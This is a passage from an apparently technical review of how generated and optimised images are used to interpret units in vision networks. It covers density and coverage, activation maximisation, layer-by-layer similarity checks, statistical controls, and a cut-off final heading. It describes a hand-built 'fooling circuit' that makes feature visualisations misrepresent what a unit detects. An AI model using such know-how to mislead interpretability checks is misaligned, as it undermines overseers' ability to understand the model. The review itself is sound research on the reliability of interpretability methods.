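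The good results at low frequencies may seem to conflict with Cozzolino and colleagues' experiments, in which swapping the lowest frequency band alone was enough to change a detector's decision. Both results may even involve the same band. In the low-frequency tests, most of the generators produced 512-pixel images, which the team shrank to 256 pixels. If they filtered the smaller versions, the low-pass filter kept frequencies up to 0.05 cycles per original pixel, which is exactly where the detector's most important band ended.

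Both results can be true because images of different classes differ much more than generated images differ from photographs. Suppose a low-frequency feature separates mugs from dogs by four standard deviations, and generating an image raises the feature by 0.1 standard deviations. A boundary halfway between the classes misclassifies about 2.3 per cent of images with or without the shift. But a detector that adds up shifts of 0.1 across a thousand independent features can identify generated images almost perfectly, as the earlier calculation for linear probes showed. A single unit's response would then depend far more on the class than on whether the image was generated, unless the unit happened to combine many of the shifted features.

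### Density and coverage

The *When Pretty Isn't Useful* team measured the narrowness of the generated sets with two quantities, density and coverage. Both start from a neighbourhood $B_i$ around each photograph $i$ in a feature space, which extends as far as the photograph's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other photographs. For $N$ photographs and $M$ generated images $y_j$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\{i : y_j \in B_i\}\big|, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : \text{some } y_j \in B_i\}\big|.$$

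Density is high when generated images fall where photographs are crowded. Coverage is the share of photographs with at least one generated image nearby.

A set of ten photographs might show seven mugs on tables and three in sinks. If each generated image falls into the neighbourhoods of four table photographs, and each of the seven table neighbourhoods contains at least one generated image, then with $k = 2$ the density is $4/2 = 2$ and the coverage is $7/10 = 0.7$. The generated images are all convincing mugs, but the coverage is below 1 because none of them resembles a mug in a sink.

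When prompted with class names, many of the generators that produced poor training images had high density, so their images were concentrated around common kinds of photograph. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Sana had low density and low coverage, which suggests that many of their images fell outside the range of the photographs. Prompting with detailed captions instead raised coverage and lowered density.

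The team used CLIP features, which can encode whether an image was generated or photographed. Some of the missing coverage could therefore arise because generated mugs lie slightly apart from photographed ones in feature space, even when they show the same scene. But the captions did not change the decoder, so the improvement they brought must be mostly due to content.

*GenSyn10* (2026) compares images from three recent open generators with the photographs of CIFAR-10. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the photographs' neighbourhoods, was 0.244. Recall, the share of photographs that fall within the generated images' neighbourhoods, was 0.263. Roughly three quarters of each set therefore had no close counterpart in the other, even though the generated images had lost their fine detail when they were shrunk to 32 pixels. Two samples of photographs wouldn't overlap completely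 either, so repeating the calculation with a second set of photographs would show how much of the mismatch is due to generation.

### What typical images hide about a unit

A narrow set of generated test images can make a unit look more selective than it is, even if the unit has no origin effect. Suppose a unit responds strongly to mugs seen from the side on a table, but responds to mugs seen from above, or half hidden, no more than to other objects. Its AUC is 1 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second. If, to use invented numbers, 60 per cent of photographed mugs and 95 per cent of generated mugs are of the first kind, the AUC is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$ for photographs and 0.975 for generated images. A researcher who tested only generated images would conclude that the unit detects mugs almost perfectly, when it misses four in ten photographed mugs.

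The test would correctly show that the unit responds to mugs more than to most other things, but it would be wrong about how far that preference extends. This may be one reason the correct class names scored so close to 1 in *CoSy*, where a close-up prompt produced particularly uniform images.

Typical images can also suggest the wrong reason for a response. A unit might respond to any single object in front of a blurred background. Newer generators often produce images of mugs like this, so the unit would score well for "coffee mug" when those images are compared with ordinary photographs. Comparing them with generated images of bowls would expose the mistake, because the bowls would probably have the same kind of background.

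Generated images would be less help with a unit that responds to mugs and also, unexpectedly, to door handles. Generated images of mugs and bowls are unlikely to include a door handle, and a researcher who doesn't suspect the connection has no reason to ask the generator for one. In a large collection of photographs, door handles appear in the background of kitchens and offices, so the photographs that activate the unit most strongly could reveal that it responds to handles too.

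## Images optimised to activate a unit

Activation maximisation searches for the image that activates a unit most, without starting from a description, so it can reveal responses that nobody suspects, such as a mug unit's response to door handles. But the images it finds often activate the unit strongly in a way that photographs don't. They are the clearest known case of artificial images doing this, so it matters how much they have in common with images made from a prompt.

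### How activation maximisation works

Nguyen and colleagues define activation maximisation as the problem

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; a_i(x),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for image $x$ and the network's weights stay fixed. The usual method is gradient ascent. The program starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

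$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a_i(x)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the program may take hundreds of steps.

Without constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit often produces unrecognisable noise. Researchers therefore often build the image from waves instead of pixels, which lets them limit high frequencies. They also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. The resulting images, called feature visualisations, may show recognisable feathers or eyes, but they clearly differ from photographs.

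### Ten times the activation of photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) compared optimised images with photographs for convolutional channels throughout Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. The photographs were among the most strongly activating of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but the optimised images almost always produced activations about ten times as high.

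A unit's average activation can be about ten times higher for an optimised image than for a photograph even if the unit is responding to the same pattern in both. The team averaged each channel over positions, and optimised images often repeat one pattern across the whole frame. If a photographed pattern excites a channel at five of 49 positions and an optimised image repeats it at all 49, the average rises nearly tenfold without a stronger response at any position.

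The team also tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of photographs. These images looked no more natural, had little contrast and hardly showed anything meaningful. Two images can therefore produce the same activation without having the same content.

In the main experiment, people looked at images that activated a channel strongly or weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92 per cent of the time after seeing photographs and 82 per cent after seeing optimised images, where chance would give 50. So optimised images carry information about how a channel responds to photographs, but less than photographs themselves do.

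The tenfold ratio doesn't hold everywhere. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared optimised images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 hidden units in a ResNet-50. With a standard method, the AUC was 0.31, so the photograph produced the higher activation in about two thirds of pairs. The architecture can't fully explain this result, because other researchers have found that optimised images produce much higher activations than photographs in a ResNet-50 too. The optimisation settings probably matter a great deal.

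### The layer-by-layer similarity check

A more direct way to test whether optimised images and photographs activate a unit by the same route is to compare the activity they produce in the layers before it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this for class units in the last layer of Inception-V1. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly.

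For two images, they took all the activations in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{opt}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of one class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{opt}}$ is the average for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, a cat and an aeroplane 0.20, and a cat photograph and an optimised cat 0.21. The score is then 0.1.

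In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the scores were near 0. In these layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The scores rose only in the last third, where we would expect some agreement anyway, because the optimisation increases the activation of a class unit that takes its input from those layers. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity showed the same pattern.

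The scores for early layers need some caution because photographs of one class are only slightly more alike there than photographs of different classes, which makes the denominator small. If it is 0.02, a change of 0.002 in the correlation moves the score by 0.1. The team left out the few layers where the denominator was below 0.01. The comparison also seems to depend on layout, because the largest layer contributed 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so two identical cats on opposite sides of the frame would produce different sets of values.

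Geirhos and colleagues tested whether optimised images fail the check simply because they are out of distribution. They used two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. Within each collection, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers. The team concludes that an ordinary distribution shift can't explain the result. But this test compares the new photographs with one another and not with ImageNet's, and a change shared by a whole collection could leave its members just as similar to each other. Likewise, two generated mugs could produce nearly identical activations that both differ from those of a photographed mug.

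AlexNet, an early image classifier, shows a similar split between its intermediate layers and its output. *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018) tested it with two kinds of altered image. Some looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet labelled them as familiar objects. Others looked like ordinary photographs and were labelled wrongly. In the seven layers before the output, the noise images were no closer to regular photographs than the mislabelled images were. They were closer only in the output layer.

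*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images with sparse marks on a white canvas, optimised so that an encoder places them close to a target such as an object's name or picture. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. They take this as evidence of two separate routes to the same output. A blend of two photographs may also score lower than either one, so the drop for photograph pairs would be a useful baseline.

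### The fooling circuit

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network can be built to respond in one way to photographs and in another to optimised images. Their fooling circuit has six units:

- D responds to doughnuts, and F responds to feathers.
- E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image.
- B and C pass on the signals from D and F, unless E blocks them.
- A adds up B and C.

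With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

The table works through three images with $k = 100$ and invented activations.

| Image | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised doughnut | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

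Unit A detects feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. This happens because E stays at 0 throughout the optimisation, and when E is 0, A has the same value as D.

For E, the team trained a small separate network on ImageNet photographs and on images from many stages of the optimisation. This network correctly classified 99.5 per cent of new images. When the team gave every class unit in Inception-V1 such a circuit, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Someone testing Inception-V1 on photographs would hardly notice the change, even though every class unit's feature visualisation would be wrong.

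In a second construction, which needs no detector, the team added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only when the activation is much higher than any photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same feature visualisation, and accuracy didn't change. This method depends on the extreme activations of optimised images. Prompted images are unlikely to switch on the added units, because *CoSy* found that class units respond to them about as strongly as to photographs.

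### Could prompted images trigger such a switch?

The fooling circuit could work on prompted images, because linear probes can often detect an image's origin from a model's frozen features. If such a probe replaced E, the unit would detect feathers in photographs and doughnuts in generated images, and no test on photographs alone would reveal the second behaviour. The probe would have to be very accurate, though, because if it misclassified 5 per cent of photographs as generated, the unit would respond to doughnuts in those photographs.

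This proves that a network could treat the two kinds of image differently, but Geirhos and colleagues built the switch in by hand. Ordinary training on photographs doesn't favour developing one. If every training image is a photograph, E is always 1 and B is always 0, so training never adjusts what B passes on. Web images may include many generated ones, so an encoder trained on them may learn to represent an image's origin. But a generated image of a mug usually still has a caption about a mug, so a switch from mugs to something else wouldn't help the encoder match the image to its caption.

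The same-class check in *CoSy* is also good evidence that class units don't switch completely to a different concept on generated images. If a mug unit responded to doughnuts instead of mugs in those images, "coffee mug" would score an AUC of about 0.5. Correct class names averaged 0.98 or 0.99. Nobody has comparable evidence for most hidden units.

A weak version of the circuit seems much more plausible. A mug unit might receive a small negative input from earlier units that respond to unusually smooth surfaces. Generated mugs and some glossy studio photographs of mugs would then activate it slightly less than other photographs of mugs. This is an ordinary origin effect that can be measured by comparing activation levels.

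Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Even if someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, no rule for predicting its response to other images from this information is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. This holds for neural networks in general, because two units can share the same extremes and respond quite differently to other images. The proof doesn't cover a test with fifty mug images generated from prompts, which samples ordinary-looking images instead of searching for an extreme. That test can't guarantee anything about photographs either, but its weakness is that the sample may not be representative.

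### Letting a unit guide a diffusion model

Some methods combine activation maximisation with an image generator. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes an early version, which adjusts the generator's input code instead of the pixels. This limits the search to images the generator can produce.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, did the same with Stable Diffusion. With DDIM sampling, which adds no fresh noise, they could trace the gradient of a unit's activation back through the decoder and every denoising step to the starting noise $z_T$ and the text vectors. The program then solves

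$$\max_{z_T,\,C,\,\varnothing}\; a_i\big(\mathcal{D}(z_0(z_T, C, \varnothing))\big),$$

where $C$ and $\varnothing$ are the text vectors for the prompt and for an empty prompt at each step, $z_0$ is the finished latent and $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder.

For four units that all responded to some kind of water, the method produced realistic images of four different kinds of water. Each unit responded strongly to its own images but not to those made for the other three. The units may respond most to different kinds of water, or each set of images may activate its unit through some peculiarity of that unit. Measuring the units' activations on photographs of each kind of water would distinguish these explanations.

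An older method that changes pixels directly reached higher activations than DiG-IN, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns. The generator evidently rules out some ways to activate a unit, but not all. In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues optimised images to make a standard vision transformer disagree with another classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes. The images kept the shape of the object and gained smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The standard classifier had mostly recognised the original images with high confidence, but it gave the correct class no confidence for the optimised ones.

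The team's findings from guided images sometimes carried over to photographs. Using their method, they found that a CLIP-based classifier labelled a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". They then searched a large web collection for photographs of such scenes and found the same mistake. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often a finding carries over.

The unit can also have less control over the image. *DEXTER* (2025) learns only a text prompt and leaves the rest of Stable Diffusion alone. Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, left the prompt empty and nudged each denoising step towards images that should activate a chosen region of the human brain:

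$$\epsilon' = \epsilon - \gamma\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \bar M$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $\bar M$ is the region's average response as predicted by a model trained on brain scans, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the nudge, and $\alpha_t$ depends on the noise level. Replacing $\bar M$ with a unit's activation would apply the same method to a vision model.

Even plain prompting can involve some optimisation. If a researcher generates fifty images of mugs and keeps the one that activates the unit most, its activation will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, assuming a normal distribution. An agent that keeps rewriting its prompt to raise the activation optimises further. A *CoSy* test involves no such selection, because the prompt comes from the description and the test includes every image generated.

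Görgün and colleagues also point out that when a generator is used, it is unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which come from the generator. A guided image for a mug unit might show a saucer only because the generator usually draws one with a mug.

### Matching the activations of photographs

Optimised images don't have to take an unusual route. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

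$$a_i(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert,$$

where $h$ lists the activations in an earlier layer and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from those of the photograph. With a moderate penalty, the images passed a version of the layer-by-layer check. They were even more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Without the penalty, they drifted back towards ordinary feature visualisations.

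The penalty rewards similar activations, which accounts for part of this success. A score can exceed 1 because an exaggerated, typical example can seem more natural by this measure than a real photograph. Suppose a quarter of the variance in each photograph's activations is shared by the whole class and the rest is particular to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25, but an image with only the shared part has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with each of them.

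VITAL adjusts an image until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For each channel, the program sorts the image's activations across all positions, does the same for the photographs, and reduces the squared differences between the two lists. Suppose a channel with four positions outputs 0, 0, 1 and 6 on photographs, but 7, 8, 9 and 9 on an image that repeats one pattern everywhere. The mean squared difference is 46.5, so the repetition is heavily penalised. For hidden units, VITAL also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit under study.

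For the 90 hidden units, VITAL's images had an AUC of 0.56 against the most activating photographs, compared with 0.31 for the standard method. If the aim is for units to respond to the images as they do to photographs, the best AUC is 0.5, which VITAL came close to, although the paper treats a higher AUC as better.

A natural power spectrum isn't enough to make images optimised for a class recognisable. The MACO method fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a typical value for photographs and optimises only the phases. The ResNet-50 assigned 29 per cent of MACO's images to the intended class, against 21 per cent for the standard method and 99.9 per cent for VITAL. CLIP, which wasn't used in the optimisation, correctly classified 13 per cent of MACO's images, 7 per cent of the standard method's and 67 per cent of VITAL's, compared with 69 per cent of photographs.

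VITAL compares each channel separately and ignores where in the image the activations occur. Two channels could each have a natural distribution and still be active together in places where no photograph would activate both. The method also needs photographs that activate the unit, so it is of little help when nobody has found any.

### The missing check on prompted images

Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer check of whether units respond to ordinary prompted images as they do to photographs. In the closest study, Sen Sarma and colleagues recorded only one layer near the output.

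Its results also show that the choice of units strongly affects such a check. For prompt-only images, the average fall was 0.74 in units with a matching label, but 2.66 in labelled units that the photograph had activated to at least 80 per cent of their maximum. Part of the second fall comes from the way the units were selected, as with the study's overlap counts. JPEG copies also showed a fall by the second method, but not by the first.

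The check by Geirhos and colleagues avoids this bias because it uses every activation in a layer. For prompted images, the check would compare photographed mugs with generated mugs, layer by layer, on the scale set by photographs. A high score would be hard to interpret, since generated mugs are often unusually typical and could score well just because of that. Low scores in the middle layers, together with a normal activation in the mug unit, would be much more informative, because they would suggest that the network was producing the unit's usual response through different intermediate processing.

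## Controls that show whether a result carries over to photographs

Several controls can show whether photographs would give the same result as generated images. Each removes a different source of error, so a control that is enough for one claim may be useless for another.

### The two-by-two design

A full test includes photographs and generated images, both with and without a mug. Suppose a unit has these mean activations:

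| | Without a mug | With a mug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Generated images | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

We can write the mean of each group as

$$\bar a = b + \kappa C + \omega G + \iota\, C G,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the images show a mug and $G$ is 1 if they are generated, and each is 0 otherwise. The baseline $b$ is the mean for photographs without a mug, $\kappa$ is the concept effect in photographs, and $\omega$ is the origin effect in images without a mug. The interaction $\iota$ is the amount by which the concept effect changes when the images are generated. In the table, $b$ is 1.0, $\kappa$ is 2.0 and $\omega$ is 0.5. These add up to 3.5, but generated mugs average 3.4, so $\iota$ is −0.1.

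Comparing generated mugs with other generated images gives

$$(b + \kappa + \omega + \iota) - (b + \omega) = \kappa + \iota = 1.9.$$

The origin effect cancels, as in the with-and-without designs described earlier. Comparing generated mugs with ordinary photographs gives $\kappa + \omega + \iota = 2.4$, which overstates the concept effect by a fifth.

Only the interaction can mislead a researcher who uses generated images alone, and the researcher cannot detect it from them. A unit with $\kappa = 0$ and $\iota = 1.9$ would give the same difference of 1.9, even though mugs in photographs do not change its response.

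Some interactions are harmless. If generation doubled every activation, mean activations of 1.0 and 3.0 for photographs would become 2.0 and 6.0 for generated images. The interaction would be 2.0, but the unit would still rank the images in the same order.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes many images. With $n$ images and a standard deviation of $s$ in each group, its standard error is $2s/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $\sqrt{2}\,s/\sqrt{n}$ for a single difference. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single difference therefore takes twice as many images per group, and half of the groups are photographs.

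### An interaction in a real model

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, came across an interaction of this kind in CLIP. They examined one attention head, a component that passes information between the patches of an image, because earlier work had found that it responds to animals. To score its activation, they took the absolute value of the alignment between the head's output at each patch and the text "a photo of an animal", then averaged these values over the patches.

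The head scored higher on three dog breeds than on lighters, tennis balls and stinkhorn mushrooms, and tests on photographs and on FLUX images both detected the difference. The team then split six non-animal classes into two groups. The groups had similar scores in ImageNet photographs, but their scores clearly differed in FLUX images of the same classes. A test that used only generated images gave false positives far more often than the 10 per cent of the time it should have.

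FLUX generated both groups of images, so any effect of origin that was the same for both would have cancelled out. The interaction between origin and concept could come from the way FLUX draws particular objects or from the backgrounds it gives them. The result for dogs probably carried over to photographs because the effect of concept was much larger than this interaction.

### Removing one term at a time

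The easiest control is to compare the mugs with generated images of other concepts, which removes the unit's baseline response and any effect of being generated that is the same for all images. The researcher should make these images with the same generator, prompt template, guidance scale and number of steps as the mugs, because these settings can change an image's spectrum or composition. To test whether the unit responds to mugs or to kitchens, bowls are a better comparison than submarines because they also appear in kitchens.

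Sometimes a researcher needs photographs as the comparison images, perhaps to get a broad sample of ordinary scenes. The researcher can pass them through the generator's autoencoder, then resize and compress them exactly like the generated images. This removes the part of the origin effect that comes from decoding and file handling. If photographs without a mug averaged 1.1 after this treatment, those steps would account for 0.1 of the origin effect of 0.5. The other 0.4 would come from the denoiser or from the way the generator composes a scene, and this control can't remove it.

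Using several generators helps expose interactions specific to one of them. Ideally, they have different autoencoders, and one has none. Concept effects of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 from three generators would be reassuring, whereas 0.4, 1.9 and 3.1 would mean that no single generator can be trusted for this unit. But agreement doesn't rule out an interaction that all the generators share, such as a response to the blurred backgrounds common in images from newer generators.

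Only photographs of the concept give direct evidence about $\kappa$, and even a small set can be useful. If activations have a standard deviation of 1, the mean activation over 20 photographs of mugs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.44. That is precise enough to distinguish a unit with a concept effect of 2.0 from one that does not respond to photographed mugs, but far too imprecise to detect an interaction of −0.1.

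The photographs also have to be a fair comparison. Dünkel and colleagues checked a classifier's results on generated snow, rain and fog against OOD-CV, a set of photographs that includes scenes in bad weather. The classifier did worse on the photographs than on the generated images, which the team attributes partly to differences other than weather, such as image quality, size and noise. If so, the gap is weak evidence of whether generated snow affects a classifier as real snow does.

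### Testing whether a difference is small enough

A comparison of photographs with generated images may find no significant difference because it used too few images. Researchers in other fields often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, examined 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect" and found that almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

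The equivalence test outlined earlier avoids this mistake. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a common way to carry it out. The researcher sets a margin, $\Delta$, which is the largest difference to be tolerated, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a true difference above $\Delta$, and the other tests whether they rule out one below $-\Delta$. If both succeed at the 5 per cent level, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

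Suppose the estimated interaction is −0.1, activations have a standard deviation of 1, and the margin is 0.5:

| Images in each of the four groups | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.57 to 0.37 | Undecided |
| 100 | −0.43 to 0.23 | Within the margin |
| 5,000 | −0.15 to −0.05 | Within the margin, but not zero |

An ordinary significance test would detect no difference with either 50 or 100 images, but only the larger sample rules out an interaction big enough to matter.

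The margin should be based on the claim and fixed before anyone sees the results. Tomek's team gives the example of a drug that weakens muscle. If explaining the weakness would take a fall of about 0.3 pH units, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to rule out acidity as the full explanation. A preference of 2.0 for mugs over bowls would remain despite an interaction of 0.5. A *CoSy* score is more sensitive. By the earlier AUC calculation, an origin effect of 0.5 standard deviations gives a wrong description a score of 0.64, while an effect of 0.2 gives it only 0.56.

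When theory doesn't suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. That seems a poor rule for this purpose, because a researcher with few photographs would get a wide margin and pass the test easily.

Narrow margins need large samples. For an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence between two independent groups that don't differ at all, Lakens gives these sizes:

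| Margin, in standard deviations | Images in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 429 |
| 0.1 | 1,713 |

*CoSy*'s same-class check uses 50 images of each kind. With that many, the narrowest margin that gives the same chance of success is about 0.6. For near-identical pairs with a correlation of 0.95, his formula gives about 22 pairs for a margin of 0.2. However, these pairs don't cover scenes that the generator composes itself.

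### Ranking responses among 1.2 million photographs

A mean activation of 3.4 on generated images is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the unit usually responds. For comparison, a researcher can record the unit's activations on a large collection of photographs and find where the generated images would rank among them.

*Letting the neural code speak* did this for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. It predicted the neurons' responses with "digital twins", networks trained on recordings of their activity. The V4 twin predicts each neuron's response as a weighted combination of features from a ResNet-50, so the weights are much like a learned feature direction.

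The procedure for each neuron had four steps:

1. The twin predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and a language model summarised detailed captions of the 15 that ranked highest.
2. The language model turned this description into 15 prompts, and the generator Imagen 4.0 drew the images.
3. The team rotated each image by various angles, shifted it by up to 1.5 per cent of its width or height, rescaled it by up to 10 per cent, and kept the version with the strongest predicted response.
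4. They ranked that response among those to the 1.2 million photographs.

For neurons with enough baseline activity, they also described the least activating photographs and looked for images that would suppress the response. As a control, they put random photographs through the same rotations, shifts and rescaling. The table gives the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold.

| Area and threshold | Images generated from the description | Random photographs |
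|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The control shows that rotating and rescaling an arbitrary photograph is rarely enough to produce an extreme response. It doesn't rule out an origin effect, because all the control images were photographs. If responses follow a normal distribution, an origin effect of half a standard deviation moves an image from the 90th percentile to the 96th. Generated images of other content would have been a better control. The team could have tested each neuron on the images it had already made for the others.

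The suppressing images partly make up for this. Imagen generated both the suppressing and the activating images, and the two sets changed the responses of most V4 neurons in opposite directions. An effect of being generated that raised every response could not explain this difference, so the content of the images must strongly affect the responses. The evidence is weaker for V1, where suppression often failed.

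The random photographs also seem to have been held to a stricter test than the generated images. A neuron counted as a success if its best generated image passed the threshold. If the best of 15 random photographs were scored the same way, it would pass the 95th percentile by chance for $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54 per cent, of neurons, and the 99th for 14 per cent, even before any rotation. The reported rates of 8.8 and 0.0 per cent are much lower, so the team probably didn't score the best of 15 random photographs. A fairer control would narrow the gap, but the 84.4 per cent reported for generated images is still far above the 14 per cent expected by chance.

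Two further limits are harder to remove. The language model, the generator and the V4 twin had all probably learned from images like those in ImageNet, so they may agree with one another in ways that the neurons don't share. Also, nobody showed the generated images to the monkeys. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, measured human volunteers' brain activity while they looked at both kinds of image. A face region and a body region responded more to artificial images chosen for maximal predicted activation than to photographs chosen in the same way. This could be an effect of the images' origin, or the artificial images may have shown the preferred content more clearly than any available photograph.

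### Correcting many generated images with a few photographs

Because images are easy to generate, a study can measure the wrong quantity very precisely. With 5,000 generated mugs and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is only 0.014, but the average is still 3.4, compared with 3.0 for photographs. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, list bias and understated uncertainty among the common pitfalls of treating generated data as real.

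Several recent methods use a few real examples to correct for this. Prediction-powered inference, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reviews, estimates the systematic error of a large artificial dataset from a small real one and subtracts it. Adapted to a unit's mean activation, the estimate could be

$$\hat\theta = \bar a_{\text{photo}} + \lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{gen},N} - \bar a_{\text{gen},n}).$$

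Here $\bar a_{\text{photo}}$ is the average over $n$ photographs, $\bar a_{\text{gen},n}$ is the average over the matching images generated from their captions, and $\bar a_{\text{gen},N}$ is the average over many more images generated from other captions of the same kind. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the generated images count.

Suppose the unit's response averages 3.2 to 20 photographed mugs, 3.6 to their generated partners, and 3.4 to 5,000 other generated mugs. The partners average 0.2 more than the other generated mugs, so these 20 scenes seem to excite the unit 0.2 more than usual. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate for photographs is $3.2 - 0.2 = 3.0$.

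The gain in precision depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the activations for a photograph and its partner. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 photographs then give an estimate as precise as about 56 would without the generated images, but at 0.3 they match only about 22.

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of pairing for text, generating each artificial text from one real text. They show that, in large samples, artificial data that carry no information about the real data do not make the estimates worse. Their method also needs a large collection of unlabelled real texts. For images, captions of mug scenes would have to replace those texts, and the correction fails if the captions describe tidier scenes than the photographs show.

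Bashari and colleagues use a different safeguard for significance tests. They count a difference as significant if it passes the test on the photographs alone at a chosen level, such as 10 per cent. They also count it if it passes at a looser level, such as 15 per cent, on the photographs and at 10 per cent on the photographs and generated images pooled. With these levels, the false-positive rate can't exceed 15 per cent, however bad the generated images are.

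On the CLIP attention head, this procedure detected the response to dogs more often than a 10 per cent test on photographs alone. But a 15 per cent test on photographs alone had the same detection rate and roughly the same false-positive rate for the groups without animals. For this head, then, using generated images had no advantage over loosening the threshold.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that works with as few as 15 photographs. It produces a list of possible labels for an image that should include the right one with a chosen probability, but it doesn't estimate a unit's activation. Experiments with these lists still show that results from realistic generated images can fail to carry over to photographs. Lists calibrated only on convincing FLUX images of Siberian huskies included the right label for about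 60 per cent of husky photographs, instead of the intended 95.

All these corrections need at least a few photographs of the concept. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) describes a method that needs none, because it uses the gaps between real and artificial data in other tasks. To apply it to a unit, a researcher would take, say, 19 other concepts and, for each, subtract the unit's average response to generated images from its average response to photographs. If the new concept is exchangeable with these, meaning that its gap is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, there is a 90 per cent chance that its gap lies between the smallest and largest of the 19. If those are −0.9 and +0.1, and the unit's average response to generated images of the new concept is 3.4, the 90 per cent range for its average response to photographs is 2.5 to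 3.5, before allowing for sampling error.

The assumption of exchangeability is the weak point. Concepts often lack photographs because they are rare or strange, like a horse with antelope horns, and a generator may draw these less faithfully than mugs and bowls. Tan and Zrnic's method can give more weight to the most relevant tasks, but someone still has to judge which tasks are most relevant.

### Which controls each claim needs

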